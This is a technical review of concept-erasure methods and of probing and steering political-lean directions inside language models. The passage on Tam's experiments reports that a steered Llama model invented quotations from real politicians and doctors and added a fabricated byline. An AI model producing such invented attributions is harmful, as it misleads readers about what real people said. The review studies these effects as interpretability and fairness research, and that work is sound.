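LEACE barely lowers profession accuracy here, but it does almost nothing to stop a nonlinear probe from recovering gender. Deleting 18 dimensions still lets the probe predict gender with 97.1% accuracy. Bringing it within about 2.5 points of chance requires deleting 618 of the 768 dimensions, which lowers profession accuracy by 14.5 points. A projection can only delete whole directions, along with any unrelated information they carry, so the 618 are not all "gender directions". The second row is the relevant one for anyone hoping to delete a single political direction.

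Accuracy alone slightly understates LEACE's effect. Saillenfest and Lemberger also report a description length, which measures how hard it is for a probe to learn the attribute. For gender, it rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits after LEACE, so the information had become harder to extract. The description length was much higher, at 192 kilobits, after LEOPARD cut the embeddings to 150 dimensions.

On the DIAL tweets, a nonlinear probe identified dialect 88.0% of the time before any edit and 84.5% after LEACE, while sentiment accuracy barely changed, from 75.8% to 75.7%. LEOPARD lowered dialect accuracy to 57.2%, but this required reducing the embeddings from 300 dimensions to 15, and sentiment accuracy fell to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM, two older erasers that are not restricted to projections, did better on this dataset, with 53.7% for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger explain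 the difference by the limits of linear projection when a model encodes an attribute nonlinearly.

### Removing the dependence in small steps

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a small neural network to transform the embeddings, so it is not limited to projections. The training aims to minimize the new embeddings' statistical dependence on the attribute while preserving their dependence on the original embeddings. Obliviator measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the label. With suitable kernels, the criterion is zero only when the embedding and the label are independent.

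In tests that used a single network to do all of this at once, accuracy for both gender and profession fell at first and then levelled off with gender still readable. Obliviator therefore repeats two steps. A network removes some of the dependence on the attribute, and then a second calculation reorganises the result to bring out the information worth keeping, using only functions that have no covariance with the attribute. The output becomes the input of the next round. A supervised version also uses the labels of the useful task to try to preserve the information that predicts them.

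After erasure with Obliviator, the probes that Akbari and colleagues used predicted gender and dialect no better than guessing. After erasure with the best earlier method, probes still beat guessing by 8 points on Bias in Bios and by 9 and 12 points on two versions of DIAL, using unmodified BERT embeddings and no task labels. The gaps were 12 to 14 points when the researchers first fine-tuned BERT for the task and let the erasure methods use task labels.

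How much accuracy the useful task loses depends heavily on how closely the task is tied to the erased attribute. Akbari and colleagues varied the strength of that tie by resampling DIAL. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy as the unsupervised version of Obliviator made dialect steadily harder to recover.

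| Dialect accuracy after erasure | 50% (balanced) | 60% | 70% | 80% (most skewed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

On balanced data, nearly complete erasure lowers sentiment accuracy by less than a point. On the most skewed data, it lowers accuracy by 14.6 points, which leaves the sentiment classifier not much better than chance. Most of that drop comes late in the erasure. When dialect can still be predicted with 75% accuracy, sentiment accuracy has fallen by only two points.

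Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which gives the method a misleading estimate of how dialect and embedding are related. A better estimate would still leave some loss of accuracy, because a classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect must call tweets "happy" equally often in both dialects. Suppose it does so half the time. In the most skewed sample, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy, so the classifier must wrongly call at least 30% of all tweets in that dialect sad. Only 20% of the other tweets are happy, so it must wrongly call at least 30% of all those tweets happy. On tweets with this skew, even a classifier that could otherwise identify sentiment perfectly would drop to 70% accuracy.

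Political text falls somewhere on this scale. If the two parties wrote about every subject equally often, erasing party might reduce a subject classifier's accuracy very little. The more each party keeps to its own subjects, the closer the loss is to those in the right-hand columns.

The trade-off between erasing gender and keeping profession information also varies by language model. Akbari and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with embeddings from GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek LLM 7B. GPT-2 gave about the same trade-off as BERT, while the two newer models kept more of the profession information at the same level of erasure. With DeepSeek and task labels, gender prediction fell to guessing level and profession accuracy dropped only mildly. They conclude that the trade-off depends partly on how each model mixes the two properties, and not only on who works in which profession.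 Results from BERT, released in 2018, may therefore overstate how much other information is lost when an attribute is erased from a current model.

### Keeping everything except the label

Simai and colleagues use a conditional autoencoder, which must rebuild each original embedding from the edited version plus the gender label. This method preserves more of the useful information than Obliviator does, and it requires gender labels but no profession labels.

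On BERT embeddings of the biographies, this brought a nonlinear probe for gender down to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of gender accuracy, Simai and colleagues measured about 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them. The advantage held for the other models:

| Model | Gender, nonlinear probe | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
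|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

These are good results, but the erasure is incomplete. Always guessing "male" would match the label on 53.7% of the biographies, and the probes still beat that by two to nine percentage points. Simai and colleagues also report the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

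These experiments do not achieve the exact reconstruction and exact independence that the method's proof requires. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is already independent of gender, which is plainly untrue of professions.

To see what happens when that last assumption fails, Simai and colleagues built artificial data from three hidden numbers and an attribute with four values. They tied the attribute to the first number and varied the strength of the tie. After erasure, probes predicted the attribute no better than chance at any strength, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first number became gradually harder to recover as the tie strengthened, but most of it survived at moderate strengths.

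A real example of such a tie comes from their experiment on toxic language. They grouped prompts into 20 topics and found that the topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An eraser that pushed the accuracy of predicting toxicity below 71.4% would have to destroy some information about the topic. One could do the same calculation for party by training a classifier on subject labels alone. Its accuracy would mark the point below which erasing party starts to remove information about the subject.

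### Staying close to natural embeddings

An edit can also do damage by moving an embedding to a point that no real text would produce. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) assumes that real embeddings occupy a thin, curved region of the full space, and that an edit that stays within this region will disturb other information less.

The method trains a nonlinear probe for the attribute and finds the direction in which a small move of each text's embedding changes the probe's prediction most. It keeps only the part of that move that lies along the main directions in which the nearest unedited embeddings differ from one another, and limits the move to a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It does this 60 times, training a new probe every eighth round. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with two quick linear edits: LEACE and the removal of two directions along which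 the groups differ most in spread.

Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on three attributes: gender in Bias in Bios, safety labels on model responses, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each erasure method, they measured how far above chance a new nonlinear probe scored when performance on the useful task could drop by at most a set number of points.

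After LEACE, the probe averaged about 18 points above guessing, and after iterative nullspace projection it averaged about 14. After MANCE++, it averaged 1.6 points above guessing when task performance could drop by at most one point, and essentially zero when task performance could drop by up to three. Those averages cover only the cases in which a method stayed within the limit. MANCE++ did so in 33 of 39 cases at the one-point limit and 37 at the three-point limit. Moves of similar size that weren't restricted to natural directions left the probe 6 to 10 points above guessing.

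For sycophancy, the two quick linear edits were enough. A nonlinear probe then scored 56.3%, when guessing would score 56.0%. After the same edits, the probe still scored 11.5 points above guessing for safety and 14.8 points above for gender. Linear methods can therefore sometimes remove everything a neural network can find, but there is no way to tell in advance whether they would do so for political party. Applying these two edits and then a nonlinear probe would be a quick first test.

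Gender was the hardest to erase because it is linked to profession. When profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models. With a five-point limit, it did so in 12 models, while Obliviator did so in none. A test on 40 facial attributes showed the same pattern. MANCE++ kept the loss within one point for 39 of the 40 when the five attributes to preserve were those least correlated with the erased one, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated.

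These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Avitan and colleagues chose each method's best round by its score on the same held-out texts they used for the reported results, and they measured what remained with a fairly small neural network trained on 7,200 examples. They describe their results as measurements under one fixed probe, not as a guarantee.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

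Akbari and colleagues erased an attribute with a single large network, and neural-network probes trained on the edited embeddings scored no better than guessing. A support vector machine, a different kind of nonlinear classifier, still recovered the attribute about 80% of the time. When they compressed the edited embeddings into fewer dimensions and trained the neural networks again, those also reached about 80%. The first probes were misleading because the embeddings still contained the information, in a form that made those probes hard to train.

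They therefore train a neural network three times from different starting points and a support vector machine with seven settings, then report the highest accuracy from the ten attempts. Simai and colleagues use a deeper network with three restarts. Earlier studies often relied on one small network with standard settings, which is one reason methods such as FaRM look better in some papers than in others. For instance, Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard neural network limited to 20 passes through the data, and its accuracy on DIAL was within four points of guessing after either FaRM or KRaM was applied.

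Akbari and colleagues also suggest checking a probe's accuracy on its own training examples. A flexible network can usually memorise labels if the points are far enough apart. If it can't, the two groups probably overlap almost everywhere, which is stronger evidence of erasure than poor accuracy on new texts. After erasure with Obliviator, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers dropped to near guessing level. The check is limited because a powerful enough network could memorise the labels of nearly any finite set of texts in a high-dimensional space.

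### What happens when another system uses the edited vectors

Saillenfest and Lemberger also trained profession classifiers on the edited biographies to see whether the classifiers still treated women and men differently. With the original embeddings, the classifiers' accuracy differed between women and men by about 16 percentage points (root mean square across professions). Women's accuracy advantage tended to be larger in professions with a larger share of women (correlation 0.84).

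After LEACE and LEOPARD cut the embeddings to 250 dimensions, the typical gap was about 11 points and the correlation was 0.13. Profession accuracy fell from 79.5% to 70.1%. The classifier had largely stopped treating women as more likely to be nurses, for example, but it still made more mistakes for one gender than the other in many professions. At 50 dimensions, a probe could hardly detect gender, but the typical gap was still about 8 points. Part of the explanation may be that the gap compares men and women within one profession, and erasing gender over the whole population does not guarantee anything about that comparison.

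Using edited vectors inside a running language model is harder than training a new classifier on them. The model's remaining layers need activations that have a fixed number of dimensions and resemble those from training. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input, so it may not fit back into the model. MANCE keeps the number of dimensions the same, but it has to search the stored embeddings for each new text's nearest neighbours.

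Simai and colleagues inserted their rebuilt activations into Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to make its text less toxic. They trained the autoencoder on the final layer and used it to rebuild each activation with the label "non-toxic". The output became unusable. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations with their original labels did the same damage, so the cause was small reconstruction errors rather than the change of label.

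The successful edit left the original activation in place and added only the difference between its "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity rose only to 3.81. But this is steering rather than erasure, because the sum still contains the whole original activation. In these experiments, the edit that could have removed information broke the model's fluency.

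### Document search, where linear erasure works well

Linear erasure works much better when the system using the vectors is simple. Search engines and clustering programs often compare document embeddings by dot product or distance. They do not train a nonlinear probe, so what such a probe could recover does not directly affect their results.

Fan and colleagues describe a political scientist who wants to group senators' tweets and congressional bill summaries by subject. A standard clustering program tends to put the tweets in some groups and the summaries in others, because the two kinds of text differ so much in style. After LEACE is used to erase information about each text's source, the groups mix tweets and summaries on the same subject, such as immigration.

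Suppose, for example, that the first number in an embedding is 1 for tax cases and −1 for criminal cases, and the second is 3 for German and −3 for French. A German summary of a tax case is (1, 3), the French summary of the same case is (1, −3), and a German summary of a criminal case is (−1, 3). The dot product of the two tax summaries is 1 − 9 = −8, while that of the two German summaries is −1 + 9 = 8, so a search for documents similar to the German tax summary returns the criminal case. If language and subject are unrelated in the collection, LEACE deletes the second number. The products become 1 and −1, and the search returns the French summary of the tax case.

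In one multilingual search task, LEACE raised the share of queries whose top result was the matching document from 18% to 83%. To test clustering, Fan and colleagues used newspaper articles, bill summaries and executive orders that experts had sorted into 21 policy areas. They measured purity, the extent to which each cluster contains texts from a single area. Purity improved for all ten embedding models and every combination of sources. With one small model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.55 for bills and newspapers, but for some other pairings it rose by only about 0.01. Performance on an unrelated standard search benchmark did not fall, so the edit had not damaged the embeddings more generally.

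The same approach could help someone compare what Democrats and Republicans say about a subject without party-specific wording dominating the comparison. When the parties favour different subjects, it would carry the same risk as other forms of linear erasure. Fan and colleagues assume in their analysis that content and source are uncorrelated, and they warn that if the two are related, LEACE also alters the part of the embedding that represents content and can introduce bias.

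## Probing studies: is political lean a single direction?

The biographies and tweets in the erasure experiments came with gender or dialect labels, but political lean has no ready-made label. Researchers have to choose what to measure, such as how a politician votes, which party someone supports or what a text argues, and the direction they find depends on that choice.

### A score computed from votes

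Much of the US work uses DW-NOMINATE, a score of legislators' ideology computed from their recorded (roll-call) votes. As Nourji (2026) explains in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, the method places each legislator at a point and adjusts the points until they reproduce the votes as well as possible, so legislators who usually vote together end up close to each other. The main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). A second dimension captures divisions that matter only in some periods, such as regional or racial ones.

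Suppose three legislators sit at −0.5, 0 and 0.6 on a line. A bill can separate the legislator at either end from the other two. If the two at the ends often vote together against the one in the middle, no positions in that order can reproduce the votes, and a second dimension improves the fit.

When parties are strongly polarised, legislators' votes follow the party split, so one dimension fits the votes well even if members differ on several underlying issues. The political scientists Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showed this in a 2014 study, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites. Similarly, a linear probe trained to predict a single number can't show that political lean is a single direction, because it returns one direction however many the model has.

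### Finding the score in attention heads

Kim and colleagues used the scores of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress. They asked a model to generate a statement by each politician and began each reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded activations at that point, before the model wrote any of the statement.

Kim and colleagues used a separate linear probe for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, the components that bring in information from other tokens. They trained the probes on half the politicians and predicted scores for the other half, then swapped the halves. They measured success by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

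| Spearman correlation | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head, linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best head, nonlinear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best 32 heads, predictions averaged | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Linear probe, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, same 32 probes | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The shuffled scores show how well a probe could do by chance with so many heads to choose from. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones, which Kim and colleagues take as support for a linear representation. But they compared the probes on unedited activations, so the result doesn't show how much a nonlinear probe could recover after linear erasure. In the case of gender, nonlinear probes could still recover nearly all of the information after linear erasure.

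For the last row, they prompted the models with the names of 400 US news outlets and applied the politician probes without retraining. The predictions agreed well with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles for slant.

### Ideology, party or a familiar name

Party alone could produce a correlation of 0.85. If the parties are equal in size and every Republican scores above every Democrat, assigning one score to every Democrat and a higher one to every Republican gives a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the true scores. Both conditions nearly hold in recent Congresses, so the results for politicians don't establish that the probes can distinguish a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one.

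The probes may also depend on what the model associates with a name. Nourji repeated the experiment with a prompt that had nothing to do with politics, asking the model to reverse the letters of each politician's name. New probes trained on those activations still predicted the scores well:

| Best head, Spearman correlation | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the politician | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
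| Reverse the letters of the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

So much of the signal is available as soon as the model processes a familiar name. The news test doesn't rule out this explanation, because Fox News also has a political reputation.

Kim and colleagues' better evidence against it comes from running a probe, token by token, over essays that name no politician. The probe gave liberal scores to a passage about a woman's right to make decisions about her own body, and conservative scores to one that described abortion as ending a human life. These are selected examples, and Kim and colleagues leave a systematic test to later work.

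The direction found in text also carries over to images. In a thesis, Zhang (2026) trained probes on text and applied them to the image tokens of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. The average probe scores for 550 official portraits of members of Congress correlated with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores at 0.54. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58. Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise some of the faces. In that case, the result shows that the model links a member's face and name to the same political association.

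### What changes when the direction moves

Kim and colleagues also steered the models by adding multiples of the probe weights to the most predictive attention heads while the models wrote about nine political issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the slant of the essays, and its ratings closely matched the average of ten human raters on a sample of 21. Steering to the right made the text more conservative in all three models. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna.

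One of Llama-2's ten most predictive heads is in layer 26, where a probe reached 0.84. But steering only the heads in layers 22 to 32 had no measurable effect on slant (a correlation of −0.02), while steering only those in earlier layers produced a correlation of 0.54. The two groups may contain different numbers of heads, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that political lean remains easy to read in late layers, where changing it no longer affects the text.

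*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested whether the same kind of direction affects other political tasks. The experiments used Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, with seven steering strengths and between 8 and 96 steered heads.

In the first task, the models classified 240 policy statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress. Llama-2 labelled most of them conservative when Zhang steered it left and liberal when Zhang steered it right. Zhang compares this to a change of viewpoint, since a statement in the centre lies to the right of someone on the left. Qwen usually behaved the same way. Llama-3.1 did the opposite at four of the five settings for the number of heads, so steering it left produced more "liberal" labels.

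The correlations behind these findings were often above 0.8 in absolute value, but each comes from only seven averages, one per steering strength. They measure how steady the trend was, not how large. The correlations for Llama-3.1 and Qwen also each changed sign at one setting, which makes it hard to predict what a given edit will do.

In the voting task, Zhang asked the models whom a liberal or a conservative would most likely vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump. For a liberal, the models overwhelmingly answered Biden at every steering strength. Their answers for a conservative varied more, and steering Llama-2 to the right made it *more* likely to answer Biden. Zhang concludes that models have several political structures that are only partly separate, and that the direction found from politicians' names is not the one that determines answers about voting.

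The voting results are weak evidence for that conclusion. The prompt states the voter's ideology, so the question about the liberal has an obvious answer, which a model with only one political direction could also give. Zhang considers this possibility in the thesis and suggests that the stated persona may fix the model's internal state too firmly for steering to change it. Another suggestion is that alignment training favours answers that happen to resemble mainstream liberal speech. Neither explanation requires a separate voting direction.

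In the last task, which bears most directly on neutrality, Zhang told Llama-2 to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral and used GPT-5 to label the results. Steering left produced more left-leaning rewrites, and steering right produced more right-leaning ones. In one example about transgender students, the left-steered model added a reference to "systemic oppression", although it had been told to remove bias. The direction therefore influences both what the model writes and what it treats as neutral.

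### Economic, diplomatic, civil and social lean

A person can be left-wing on taxes and right-wing on policing, so some researchers measure political lean on more than one axis. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, scores models separately on economic and social questions.

One direction can capture much of the political lean in texts about a single subject. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) plotted activations from Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for texts about globalisation and about the economy. For each subject, left, centre and right texts fell roughly in order along one main direction. This does not show whether the two subjects share a direction.

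Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, compared directions across four areas, each with a left and a right pole:

| Area | Left pole | Right pole | Topics include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
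| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

The study had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 US news headlines. It then used three methods to find directions in eight models: the difference between group averages, a trained linear probe, and RepE, which takes the direction along which the differences between paired statements vary most.

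Cosine similarity compares two directions and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the RepE directions for economic equality and civil authority had a cosine similarity of 0.85, so a left-wing position in one area had almost the same direction as a right-wing position in the other. At layer 28, the similarity was −0.17, close to a right angle.

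Ablating one of two directions with a similarity of 0.85 leaves about 53% of the other's length. At −0.17 it leaves about 98%, so by layer 28, removing the economic direction would hardly change the civil one.

Hu and colleagues also trained a probe on left and right statements from all areas together. It was accurate on held-out statements of the same kind but less accurate on statements from other sources, including some based on a political questionnaire. Probes trained on a single area transferred better. A probe trained on all areas may learn a mixture that fits one dataset but doesn't transfer to others.

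The separation warrants some caution. The 0.85 comes from RepE, the least accurate of the three methods at telling left from right. Each area also has its own topics, which could partly account for the differences between directions. The labels also build in a view of politics by placing liberty on the left, even though the civil topics include guns, where American conservatives usually argue for liberty. This conflict may help explain why the civil area had the lowest probe accuracy in all eight models.

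Other evidence suggests that the areas are linked. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning answers to economics questions. The model's answers also moved right on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved them left. Answers to questions meant to be unrelated, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

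Training on musical taste had similar effects, with exceptions. For example, a model trained to prefer classical music moved somewhat left on the environment. Graham and colleagues attribute this shift to the model's persona of a snobbish music professor. They measured answers and did not examine activations, so the link between areas could be a shared direction or something more complicated, such as a type of person the model has learned to imitate.

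Both sets of findings make sense if each area has a shared part and a part of its own. Suppose the average difference between left and right texts is (1, 1, 0) for economic texts and (1, 0, 1) for civil ones, where the first number is the shared part. If the two subjects are equally common and each is evenly split between left and right, the overall difference is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Ablating that single direction has this effect:

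| Left–right difference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Economic texts | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Civil texts | (1, 0, 1) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) |
| All texts | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The edit achieves linear guardedness over all texts together, but half the original distance between left and right remains within each subject. This is called conditional leakage, and a single deletion leaves more of it when political lean is more divided by subject.

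### Politics in conversations about other things

Political lean is also readable from text that isn't about politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B to guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from what they wrote online. One dataset covered 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party. The other covered about 2,000 Reddit users. The researchers labelled the Reddit users by their well-received comments in a conservative or a Democratic forum, then removed comments from those two forums before the test.

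The guesses were scored by F1, which combines the share of a party's supporters the model identifies with how often its guesses for that party are right. Random guessing scores about 0.5. The model's most confident guesses about each user decided the result for that user.

| F1 for GPT-4o | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Whole user, topics other than politics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
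| Whole user, politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, a user's comments on other topics predicted their political lean nearly as well as their comments on politics did. These other topics included economics debates about the minimum wage, but accuracy stayed high when the researchers used classifiers to filter out text that might be explicitly political. On Debate.org, religion was particularly informative, at 0.742, while sports, music, fashion and films were less informative.

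Words such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift" tended to appear in texts where GPT-4o's guesses were confident, and its confident guesses were more often right. Some words linked to confident guesses, such as "abortion", were about equally common among both parties' supporters, so the model must also have used the context around them. The users had all declared or displayed their politics, and the politics of less open people may be harder to guess.

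Lee and colleagues tested answers, not activations, but a model can only answer from information in its activations. The cues they found span religion, cars and entertainment, so a direction learned from politicians' names, or from their tweets as in Tam's probe, might miss many of them.

### Left and right outside the United States

Most of these labels are American, and the directions predict political lean better in some countries than in others. Kim and colleagues tested their US-trained probes for Llama-2 on 411 political parties around the world, comparing the results with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, a database of party programmes. The overall correlation was 0.53. It was 0.92 in New Zealand, 0.88 in Canada and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. The national figures are rough because each country has only a few parties.

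Nourji trained new probes on the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using scores computed from members' votes much as DW-NOMINATE scores are. The best heads reached only 0.42 to 0.67 for 695 members. Probes for US Congresses of the same period reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the gap. Nourji suggests that the models may have seen less English text about European politicians, and that the European left–right divide may not match the American one. The European Parliament also has a second dimension of its own, support for or opposition to European integration.

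The heads that best predicted European scores were largely the same ones that best predicted American scores, and the two rankings of heads had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. That shows where the models carry the information, but the European and American probes could still use different directions within the same head's output. In a country where the US-trained probes rank parties in reverse, an edit meant to move a model to the left could move it towards the parties that people there consider right-wing.

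## Removing political directions while the model runs

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam located a party direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and deleted it while the model was writing. Some of the resulting text was neutral, and some still clearly leaned to one side, though not always the same side.

### How the experiment worked

The 190,491 tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023. In the model's first five layers, Tam's probes barely distinguished the parties, with AUCs from 0.53 to 0.70. The AUC passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. Tam chose layer 18 for the edits because the direction was stable by then and a change there could still affect the text through about a dozen later layers.

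At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets outside its training data. The difference between the parties' average activations gave an AUC of 0.715. Tam takes this gap as a sign that party occupies several dimensions, but a probe also adjusts for noise, so a gap can appear even when the parties differ along a single line. In the two-number example that introduced LEACE, the probe's AUC was 0.785, while the mean difference would give 0.736. The gap matters because Tam removed the direction given by the probe's weights, which, unlike LEACE, can leave a difference between the parties' averages.

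The direction also combines several narrower themes. Tam ranked the sparse autoencoder's features by how much they helped predict party, and five of the top ten had recognisable political content. One activated on tweets about voting rights and democracy, and Democrats wrote all 30 of the tweets that activated it most. Another activated on heated rhetoric from either side, and its top 30 tweets were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

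For the main test, Tam wrote 150 unfinished sentences on contested subjects such as health care, taxes and affirmative action. The model completed them while Tam either ablated the party direction at layer 18 or amplified it, pushing the activation left or right by 15% to 30% of its length.

### What the model wrote after ablation

Tam prints five of the ablated completions:

| Opening | After ablation | Lean |
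|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders represents | "Vermont in the U.S. Senate", then facts about his career | None |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Help low-income workers, but raise costs and perhaps cost jobs | Balanced |
| Medicare for All would | "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy" | Conservative |
| Repealing Obamacare would | "lead to a public health crisis" | Left |
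| Packing the Supreme Court would be | "a disaster for American democracy" | Unclear |

Tam describes the Supreme Court completion as left-leaning. But it argues against adding justices, and in 2020 that was mainly a Republican position.

The examples don't include the unedited model's output, so it is hard to tell what ablation changed. The Sanders sentence might have been just as bland without an edit, since "represents" leads naturally to the name of his state. In *The Neutral Mask*, the same model gave balanced answers to different political openings without ablation. Ablation may therefore have made the Medicare answer less neutral, although the two experiments may have prompted the model differently.

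The main text also gives no overall neutrality score for the 150 prompts, so the five examples can show that ablation sometimes fails, but not how often.

Setting the component to zero may introduce a political lean. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that a component value of zero has no special meaning. They measure an edit as a "dose", where +1 is the original value, −1 is the value for a matching example of the opposite class, and a dose of 0 is the midpoint between them.

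Suppose Democratic tweets average 1 along the party direction and Republican tweets average 5, so the midpoint is 3. Ablation moves both to 0, which is further left than the typical Democratic tweet. A typical Republican tweet shifts by 5, more than the gap of 4 between the parties, so ablation would act like steering to the left. Zero is the midpoint only if the two averages are equally far from it on opposite sides, and the balanced answers in *The Neutral Mask* do not score zero.

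### Invented quotations under amplification

Amplification often reversed the model's position. When Tam pushed the activations left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive coverage. When Tam pushed them right, it called the plan "a nightmare for taxpayers." It attributed that phrase and a forecast of a 20–30% tax increase to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman from Alabama, but Tam found no record of Brooks saying this. The invented quotation appeared at the weakest setting, 15%.

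Other completions attributed invented statements to real people, including Barack Obama and doctors such as Anthony Fauci, under a leftward push, and Marc Siegel, under a rightward one. Tam judges that these people's politics broadly match the direction of the push. Readers may find such quotations more convincing than an unsourced opinion. Under ablation, the model also added a fabricated byline to the Supreme Court completion, naming the law professor Jonathan Turley and giving a date and time.

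The pushes did not always work as expected. With a rightward push, the model called packing the Supreme Court "a power grab by Trump" and then defended the legality of a 13-member court. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, with the leftward version quoting a Democratic senator and the rightward one citing medical associations. Tam counts this as a change in style rather than position.

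Pushing the model left or right also changed its answers to some questions that mentioned no policy. When asked about the American Dream, it discussed the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and racism after a leftward push, and a conservative podcast after a rightward push. Its advice on where to live changed from cities such as Portland and Seattle to cities such as Omaha and Tulsa. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan change.

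### Why some lean remained

Tam offers three explanations for the lean that remained after ablation, and more than one may be true:

- The model may lean left overall, because of its training text or because human raters preferred left-leaning answers. Such a bias would be spread through the model's weights, so deleting one direction could not remove it.
- Party may occupy several dimensions, and the probe may have found only the main one.
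- Party information may reappear after layer 18, from copies elsewhere in the activation or from nonlinear combinations that the probe missed.

Tam concludes that ablation weakens partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality. The examples support this, though an overall left lean would not explain the conservative answer on Medicare.

New probes could help test the other two explanations. A probe trained on the ablated activations at layer 18 would show what party information the edit had left there, and probes at later layers would show whether any removed information had come back. Tam's main text reports no such probes.

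Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran the layer-level check on small models that performed formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a new probe did almost exactly as well as the old one in 58 of 60 trained models. This can happen when an activation holds the same label more than once. In the activation (y, y), for example, deleting the first number breaks a probe that relied on it, but a new probe can use the second.

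An ablation can change a model's behaviour without removing the information it targets. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced a model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still recover the answer perfectly. Similarly, Tam's results suggest that the party direction influences what the model writes, but they don't show that ablation removed the information about party from layer 18.

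A small effect can be just as misleading. On two other tasks, deleting one direction lowered the accuracy of Jiang's models by at most 4.9%, after adjusting for chance. Jiang then kept training new probes and deleting their directions, up to a limit of 100 of the 128 dimensions. This removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type. Deleting the same number of random dimensions removed at most 3.9%, so the models did depend on the information, though not on any single direction.

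### How later layers can restore a deleted direction

Even if an edit removed all the party information that a linear probe could find at layer 18, a probe might find that information again at a later layer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that the layers after an edit take the edited activation as input but add their outputs to the full residual stream. Those outputs can have a component along the deleted direction.

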